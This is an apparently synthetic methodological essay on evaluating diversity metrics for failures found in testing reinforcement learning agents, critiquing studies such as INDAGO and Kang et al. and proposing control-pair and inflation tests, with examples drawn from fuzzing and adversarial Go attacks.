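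The disagreement may partly come from how the scenarios were written as numbers. A parking scenario includes the target space (1 to 20), the car's starting position (−10 to 10 on one axis and −5 to 5 on the other), its heading (0 to 1), and a 0 or 1 for each space to show whether it is occupied. If the researchers clustered these numbers without scaling them, the target space and starting position would have far outweighed the heading and the parked cars. The scenarios could then vary a lot in heading and in which spaces were occupied, yet still have an input entropy of 2%. In the driving scenarios, each type of track command has an arbitrary code number, so the distance between a straight and a left turn depends on the numbering.

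INDAGO-Nexus, the tool in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, searches for scenarios in which the agent is likely to fail and that differ from those it has already chosen. The study used the same three agents and ran each method 50 times. It counted each occupied trajectory cluster as one "unique failure".

| Agent | Tool | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INDAGO | 5 | 0% | 49% |
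| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Driving | INDAGO | 3 | 62% | 34% |
| Driving | INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |

These figures are medians, and INDAGO refers to the version that uses a genetic algorithm. In the parking tests, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 against 14.5), but they occupied more clusters. A larger set can't explain this, so INDAGO-Nexus's trajectories were more spread out. However, a car that always stops at a slight angle follows a different path to each parking space. Some of the seven "unique failures" could therefore be the same fault at different spaces, and a search that varies the target space would find more of these repeats.

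In the driving tests, INDAGO-Nexus optimized for input diversity but scored slightly lower on it than INDAGO. Its output entropy was twice INDAGO's. The driving results also varied a lot between runs. The interquartile range of the unique-failure counts was six clusters, which is more than the median. For the humanoid, both tools had a median of one unique failure, too few to show much about diversity.

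The best settings for INDAGO-Nexus also depended on the metric. For parking, choosing scenarios by a compromise between likely failure and diversity consistently gave better diversity than choosing by likely failure alone. *The Pursuit of Diversity* draws this conclusion in general, but for driving, choosing by likely failure alone gave higher input entropy and slightly more unique failures in every comparison.

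Kang and colleagues used the same kind of clustering to compare six search methods. On Bipedal Walker, input and output diversity ranked the methods very differently:

| Method | Crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
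| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 |

SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early if its states resemble those of earlier tests, ranks first on input diversity but ties for last on output diversity. The results table lists its score of 8 as input diversity, but the paper's text calls it output diversity. This weakens the paper's conclusion that SeqDivFuzz is especially good at finding diverse crash behaviours.

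QDFuzz, the approach Mazouni and colleagues developed, has the most output clusters, but its lead over random testing is smaller than the variation between repeats. The three methods with more than 7,000 crashes have 13 or more output clusters, and the three with at most 1,050 have two. The number of crashes may therefore explain much of the difference, but it can't be the only cause, because MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA and had the fewest output clusters there.

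*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) measured the entropy of all the tests a method generated, including those the agent passed. The quality-diversity approach, the family that includes MAP-Elites, found many failures, but its tests had low diversity by this measure. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the approach missed a group of failures that start with the cart stationary at −0.9. More tests were unlikely to help, because the search kept returning to the same regions. A score based only on the failures it found would not show that it had missed this group.

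### What determines the number of clusters

INDAGO, INDAGO-Nexus and the comparison by Kang and colleagues all chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score. For each failure, a program finds the average distance a to the other failures in its cluster and the average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all failures. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. All three studies accepted a larger number of clusters only if it improved the best score so far by at least 20%.

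This rule avoids splitting clusters because of noise, but it can also merge groups that are clearly separate. For example, if ten failures lie at 0 on a line, ten at 1 and ten at 10, two clusters, with 0 and 1 together, score 0.96. Three clusters score 1, the highest possible value, but the rule stops at two because the improvement is only 4%. Once two clusters score above 0.83, the rule cannot accept more than two clusters.

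This may be why low counts are common. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, 20 of the 36 average cluster counts are exactly 2.0. On MountainCar, where an agent has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, every method has two output clusters, including methods with more than 5,000 crashes.

Zero-padding can create the large gap that makes the rule stop early. The INDAGO paper shows two humanoid falls, one after just over 70 steps and the other after about 200. Suppose a set of falls is split evenly between runs of 70 and 200 steps and, independently, between robots that stay at a height of 1.2 metres and robots that stay at 1.4 metres. After padding, two runs at 1.2 metres with different lengths are 13.7 apart, while two 200-step runs at different heights are only 2.8 apart. Clustering will therefore separate the runs by length before it separates them by height.

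PCA, which INDAGO-Nexus applies before clustering, does not correct this. In the same example, the first component holds 99% of the variance and almost entirely reflects the length of the run. A tester who keeps enough components for 95% of the variance would keep only that one and lose the difference in height. Length can matter, since a robot that falls immediately may have a different fault from one that stumbles and recovers before falling. But it should not outweigh everything else just because zero is far from a normal height.

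Coverage and entropy also depend on which other failures are in the pool. The INDAGO study clustered some of its failures a second time, pooled only with failures replayed from the agent's training. The genetic algorithm's four humanoid failures covered 38% of the input clusters in the first analysis and 92% in the second. The output entropy of its driving failures fell from 13% to 7%. Percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable, even if the agent and the formula are the same.

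Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, *DreamTest*, on the same three tasks as INDAGO. The tool learns to predict how a whole run will unfold. To avoid relying on a single number of clusters, they computed coverage for every number from 2 to 40, using the same clusters for all the methods. DreamTest's failures covered more clusters than any other method's for almost every number of clusters.

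Testing a range of cluster counts gives stronger evidence than one hand-picked value, but it does not remove the effect of set size. Within a budget of 50 simulated tests, DreamTest's best version found 12.2 new driving failures on average, against 6.8 for the best competing combination. If failures fell at random into 40 equally likely clusters, 12 failures would occupy 10.5 clusters on average and 7 would occupy 6.5. With two clusters, both sets would nearly always occupy both. Testing a range of counts would therefore favour the larger set even if the two methods found equally varied failures.

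Xu and colleagues also round every scenario parameter to four decimal places and count a failure as new only if its scenario matches none that failed during training. This filter matters because INDAGO starts its search from training failures and can return them unchanged. Near-copies still pass the filter, so the researchers also look at clusters.

For the driving agent, they cluster the car's distance from the centre of the road instead of its position. Padding with zeros does less harm here, because zero means the car is in the centre of the road, which is fairly normal. They also pad the humanoid's height with zeros, so trajectory length can still dominate the humanoid's clusters.

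### What the studies cannot show without fault labels

When input and output diversity disagree, these studies can't show which better reflects the number of faults. The 42 driving failures could come from one weakness that appears on many tracks, in which case the low output entropy would be the better guide. But they could also come from several weaknesses that make the car leave the road at a similar point, and then the high input entropy would be the better guide. Someone would need to diagnose the failures to find out which explanation is right.

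INDAGO's researchers inspected two failures by hand for each agent, each from a different cluster. In one driving failure the car left the track at the last bend, and in the other the track started with a difficult left-hand bend. Turning too late on sharp bends could cause both. The two parking failures look more distinct, since one car ran out of time without reaching the right heading and the other hit a parked vehicle.

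Kang and colleagues examined four Bipedal Walker crashes, two from each of two clusters, using heatmaps that show how much each input contributed to the agent's decisions. In both crashes from one cluster, the robot fell forward after losing its support at low speed, while in both from the other it fell backward. This suggests that the clusters can reflect causes, but four crashes are too few to tell how often they do.

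Both studies also checked that the failures were avoidable. The INDAGO study continued training the agents on the failed scenarios, and the agents learned to complete them. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more robust agent succeeded in the same scenario. These checks exclude impossible tests, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped, but the remaining failures could still come from one fault or many. Retraining on one cluster at a time, then testing on the others, would give better evidence of which clusters share a fault.

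INDAGO's researchers also measured whether the tool's failures and the replayed training failures fell into different clusters. Their purity score adds the squares of the two methods' shares in each cluster, so the lowest possible score is 50%, for an even mix. They describe most clusters as highly pure because the average scores were always above 50%, but any uneven mix would score above 50%. In the driving tests, the genetic algorithm had 42 failures and the replay had 13, so clusters with no separation would score about 64%. The scores were 73% by input and 70% by output. Separation was much clearer in the parking tests, which scored 82% by both measures, against about 50% for an even mix.

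Kang and colleagues similarly found that different search methods rarely made the agent crash from the same initial seeds, and they take this as a sign that the methods reveal distinct crash behaviours. But a single fault, such as late braking, can cause crashes from thousands of seeds, so two methods could make the agent crash from entirely different seeds and still find only that fault.

Kang and colleagues used the crashes to improve the agents. Crashes found by most of the methods made the agents more robust, and those found by methods designed for diversity produced the largest gains. This suggests that seeking variety is useful, but it does not validate any particular diversity score, because the same methods often ranked differently on input diversity than on output diversity.

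## Testing a metric for surface variation and reporting the result

A tester can check whether a metric responds to faults without diagnosing every failure. A few dozen pairs of failures with known causes are enough for a useful test, which has four steps:

1. Write down what counts as the same fault.
2. Build control pairs. In a surface pair, the two failures differ only on the surface. In a fault pair, they have different faults.
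3. Compute how often a surface pair is closer together than a fault pair.
4. Add surface copies to a set of failures and record how far the diversity score moves.

### Defining the same fault

Testers should define what counts as the same fault before computing any distances, because otherwise they can adjust the definition until the metric looks good. The definition also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether braking late in fog is the same fault as braking late in clear weather.

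Attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people, show how much the difference between two failures depends on how difference is defined. In a "cyclic attack", the opponent gets KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied versions of KataGo trained on positions from this attack. The original attacker no longer won any games, but after more training it won 92% of games with a slight variant of its strategy. The variants look much alike to people, who find them equally easy to counter.

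The original attack and the variant exploit different faults if sharing a fault means that one repair removes both failures, but the same fault if it means that a person would explain both failures in the same way. The first definition suits an engineer who needs to know whether retraining has worked, and the second suits someone who wants a short list of weaknesses.

### One repair for both failures

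The repair definition has a precedent in fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* used it to separate the nine cxxfilt bugs. The researchers built every later version of the program with tools that detect memory errors, so they would still catch a bug if its crash disappeared by luck. They also read every code change that stopped a crash, and split one that contained five separate fixes.

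These labels made it possible to test the automatic filters. The filter that compares paths through the code left about 6,300 "unique" crashes per bug. Stack hashing, which groups crashes by the last few function calls, did much better, with 595 groups for the nine bugs, or 66 per bug. However, about 16% of those groups contained crashes from more than one bug. The bug with only two inputs appeared only in groups that also contained other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

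The labels also weakened a comparison between two fuzzers. AFLFast found more "unique" crashes than AFL, and the difference was highly significant (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not quite significant (p = 0.066).

Later researchers have used larger labelled collections. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, clustered text embeddings of crash reports from more than 300,000 crashes with 50 known bugs. They measured two kinds of error:

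- Purity is the share of crashes that come from the most common bug in their group. It falls when groups mix bugs.
- Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the largest group for their bug. It falls when a bug is split across groups.

Stack hashing and embeddings both averaged 98% purity, but inverse purity was 69% for stack hashing and 94% for embeddings. For xmllint, a program with eight known bugs, stack hashing produced 825 groups and embeddings produced 22. With two other embedding models, the same method put every xmllint crash into one group. A single group is useless for separating bugs, but it got a higher combined score than the 22 groups (74% against 68%) because one bug caused about 79% of the crashes. Weighting every bug equally would reduce this problem.

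Heuristic counts are still used. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, identifies crashes by their type and up to three function names. It acknowledges that this method can count one defect more than once. *PatchIsland* (2026), an automatic repair system, instead treats a new crash as a duplicate if an existing patch stops it.

For a neural policy, the nearest equivalent to a patch is retraining, which can change the agent's response to any situation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* retrained two image classifiers, each on its original data plus 85% of one cluster of misclassified images. The retrained classifiers correctly classified 67% and 69% of the cluster's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

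The gap suggests that images in the same cluster tend to be misclassified for the same reason. But the gains on other clusters were nearly the same whichever cluster the researchers added, so much of that improvement may have come from retraining itself. The original network had misclassified all of these images, so almost any retrained network would get some of them right.

A tester can measure this effect by separately retraining the agent on additional ordinary runs instead of failures. Suppose retraining on late-braking crashes fixes 60% of the failures in another group, and retraining on ordinary runs fixes 30% of them. Only the difference of 30 percentage points is evidence of a shared fault. If retraining on the crashes doesn't fix the other group, the repair may simply have been incomplete, as the cyclic attacks show.

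A tester can plant a fault without retraining the agent, for example by adding a small program that delays every brake command from the agent to the car by half a second. The policy is the same with and without the delay, so crashes that happen only with the delay have a known cause. However, planted faults may be easier to separate than natural ones. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, note that artificially injected software bugs are often shallow and that researchers generally no longer recommend them for evaluating fuzzers.

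### Replays and expert labels

Replaying a failure with one factor changed also leaves the policy unchanged. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the random noise. Replacing the false sensor reading in S with the correct one should prevent that crash. L1 has no false reading to correct, so it must have a different cause.

The change has to be specific to the suspected fault. Forcing the car to brake 10 metres before the crosswalk would prevent L1, because the car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. It would also prevent S, which has a different fault, but not L4, which has the same fault as L1 but where the car needs 16.3 metres to stop. Replays can also miss a cause when either of two factors is enough to make the agent fail, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

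Experts can label failures that nobody can repair or replay, such as those in old logs. At least two experts should label each pair independently, without seeing the metric's distances. If both call 90% of pairs "different" at random, they will agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the two experts actually agree on 90% of pairs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

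In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to rate the variety in sets of sentences. Poor-quality sentences lowered the ratings, and people struggled to judge sets of more than ten, so small sets are probably best when people rate failures too.

Language models are cheaper but have their own biases. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was shuffled. When they instead had it rate each set on a scale and averaged five ratings, its preferences matched those of human experts 80.6% of the time.

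People and language models can usually see what an agent with a neural policy did but not why, so they may group failures that have unrelated causes in the network. This could easily happen with the cyclic attacks.

### Building and scoring control pairs

Some surface changes affect only the record of a finished run, so they cannot change its fault. For example, the tester can start the log a second earlier, or reword a transcript while leaving its commands and results unchanged.

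Other changes, such as a mirrored scenario, a new road texture or a new random seed, need a new run, in which the agent may succeed or fail for another reason. L1 and S have the same listed conditions and differ only in random sensor noise, so a tester who treated every new seed as a surface change would wrongly label them as a surface pair. New runs therefore need a replay or an expert check.

Fault pairs should include failures that look alike, because almost any metric can separate a collision from a car that never moves. For Go, a tester could pair a cyclic attack with the "gift attack" that Tseng and colleagues found, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another pair, a cyclic attacker and an earlier "pass" attacker, which behave in qualitatively different ways.

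Suppose the surface pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the fault pairs have distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Comparing each surface pair with each fault pair takes 25 comparisons. The surface pairs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are closer than all five fault pairs, and those at 0.6 and 0.7 are closer than three:

(5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3) / 25 = 21/25 = 0.84

Ties count as half. A distance unrelated to faults scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. (Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve.)

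All four wrong comparisons involve the two surface pairs with distances of 0.6 and 0.7. If both pairs are mirror images, the score is 6/10 for reflections and 15/15 for the other types of change, so it helps to compute the score separately for each type. Reflecting one failure in each of these pairs before measuring might reduce both distances to 0, which would raise the overall score to 1.

Five pairs of each kind are too few for a firm conclusion. A random ordering of the ten distances would score at least 0.84 about 5% of the time (12 of the 252 possible arrangements). With 50 pairs of each kind, a 95% interval around 0.84 would run from roughly 0.76 to 0.92, if no failure appears in more than one pair.

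The score for the crosswalk failures depends heavily on the choice of distance. It is 0 when distance is computed from scenario parameters, because L1 is then closer to S than to L2 or L4, which share its fault. It is 1 when distance is computed from average acceleration over the last half-second, because L1 is then closer to both L2 and L4 than to S.

The table suggests which changes to test for each metric:

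| Metric | Surface change that inflates it | Real difference it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | moving a vehicle far from the crash | different reactions to the same conditions |
| Final state | the same crash elsewhere on the map | different runs that end alike |
| Lock-step trajectory distance | a log that starts earlier | a brief mistake in a long run |
| Dynamic time warping | more frames per second | a late reaction |
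| Discrete Fréchet distance | one bad sensor reading | a late reaction |
| Hausdorff distance | one bad sensor reading | the same path in reverse |
| Edit distance between event lists | extra uneventful steps | how hard the car brakes |
| Behaviour descriptor | a harmless change in a chosen feature | anything outside the chosen features |
| Learned embedding | lighting, objects or wording | a brief mistake averaged over a long run |
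| Mean pairwise distance | near-copies gathered at two distant points | a rare fault |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | failures with one fault spread far apart | several faults, if every failure has an exact copy |
| Spanning tree length | near-copies spread over an area | a new failure between existing ones |
| Largest subset more than t apart | surface changes larger than t | different faults less than t apart |
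| Geometric Kernel Diversity | many irrelevant parameters | different faults much closer together than σ |
| Vendi score | unrelated surface details in each failure | a rare fault among many copies |
| Number of clusters | run length, after zero-padding | nearby groups that the 20% rule merges |

### Adding surface copies to a set

The control-pair score depends only on the order of the distances, so converting them to Gaussian similarities leaves it at 0.84 at every bandwidth. To check the bandwidth and the diversity score, the tester has to add surface copies to a set and recompute its diversity score.

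Take four failures with four different faults and a similarity of 0 between them. Add one surface copy of each, with a similarity of 0.5 to its original and 0 to everything else. For comparison, add four failures with new faults to the original set instead. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the scores are:

| Score | Original set | With four surface copies | With four new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
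| Vendi score | 4 | 7.02 | 8 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spanning tree length | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Largest subset more than 0.4 apart | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest subset more than 0.6 apart | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The copies raise the Vendi score by 3.02, about three-quarters as much as four new faults do. The same weakness raised the score of the six crosswalk failures from 2.38 to 4.87. If each copy had a similarity of 0.9 to its original, the Vendi score would rise only to 4.88. Only the largest-subset count with a threshold of 0.6 is unaffected by the copies and responds fully to the new faults.

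The last column matters because a score that never changes would also resist inflation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* increased the number of image classes in sets of 100 images from one to ten. The average of one score, based on how well the images' features compress together, stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913, while geometric diversity, a determinant-based score, rose steadily. But geometric diversity's rank correlation with the number of fault clusters in random test sets was only 0.25 to 0.39 for four of the networks, so a score can pass a controlled test and still track faults only weakly.

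Replacing failures with surface copies, rather than adding copies, keeps the set the same size. Zhang and colleagues replaced some sentences in sets of four with rewordings of the others, which should lower a diversity score. In their opening example, a set of near-identical rewordings scored higher than a more varied set on a word-overlap measure (0.593 against 0.486), but lower on a Vendi score computed from sentence embeddings (1.916 against 2.689).

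Tevet and Berant compared whole sets in a similar way. They asked people to write five different responses to a prompt, then to reword one of them five times. With the best possible threshold, the accuracy of classifying the two types of set was 66% to 77% for word-overlap measures, depending on the task. It was 79% to 90% for the best embedding measure and 81% to 95% for human ratings.

### Evaluating a search with a different metric

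A metric that passes these tests can still mislead once a search optimises it. An ordinary sample may contain only a few mirror-image failures, but if the metric overstates the distance between them, a search rewarded for distance will produce many more. The control-pair score from the ordinary sample then no longer applies, so the tester should build new control pairs from the failures the search returned.

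Schloegel and colleagues found a likely example in fuzzing. MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust memory, uses the depth of function calls to guide its search. This may lead it to report more "unique" crashes per bug, because uniqueness depends on the code paths a crash takes. In a test on three programs, MemLock found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL but fewer bugs (three compared with four).

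The evaluation metric should therefore come from a different level than the one the search varied. If the search varied the scenario, for example, the metric could compare trajectories. This is not a complete safeguard, as the parking tests showed. Diagnosing a random sample of the failures gives a more independent check. If the tester used control pairs to choose the bandwidth, the final check also needs other pairs.

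### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a diversity score:

- the number of failures and test runs, and the rule for removing duplicates
- scores for random subsets of equal size, if the sets differ in size
- the exact distance and kernel, with scores over a range of bandwidths
- intervals over searches with different random seeds
- at least one metric from another level that the search did not optimise
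- the definition of a shared fault, and the results of the control-pair and inflation tests
- the same scores for a random baseline

Naming the exact distance matters because there are many in use. In *Enhancing and Evaluating Software Test Case Diversity*, Elgendy (2025) counted 79 similarity metrics in 167 papers on diversity-based software testing. The thesis also shows why a random baseline is useful, because when Elgendy reduced test suites, random selection did better than selection for diversity on some projects.

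The bandwidth σ can change which search gets the higher diversity score. Suppose one search finds failures at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and another finds them at 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.5, their Vendi scores are 3.9 and 2.1. With σ = 5, they are 1.2 and 2.0, so the order reverses. Readers would not see this reversal in a report that gave scores for only one bandwidth.

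Single runs can be equally misleading. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, one AFL run on the program nm found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Yet 63% of the 150 fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

They recommend at least ten runs per method. With three runs each, the commonly used Mann–Whitney test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because the two-sided p-value is 0.1 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The interval should describe variation between whole searches. Resampling the failures from one search can make the interval far too narrow, because they may all be variations on the first failure that search found.
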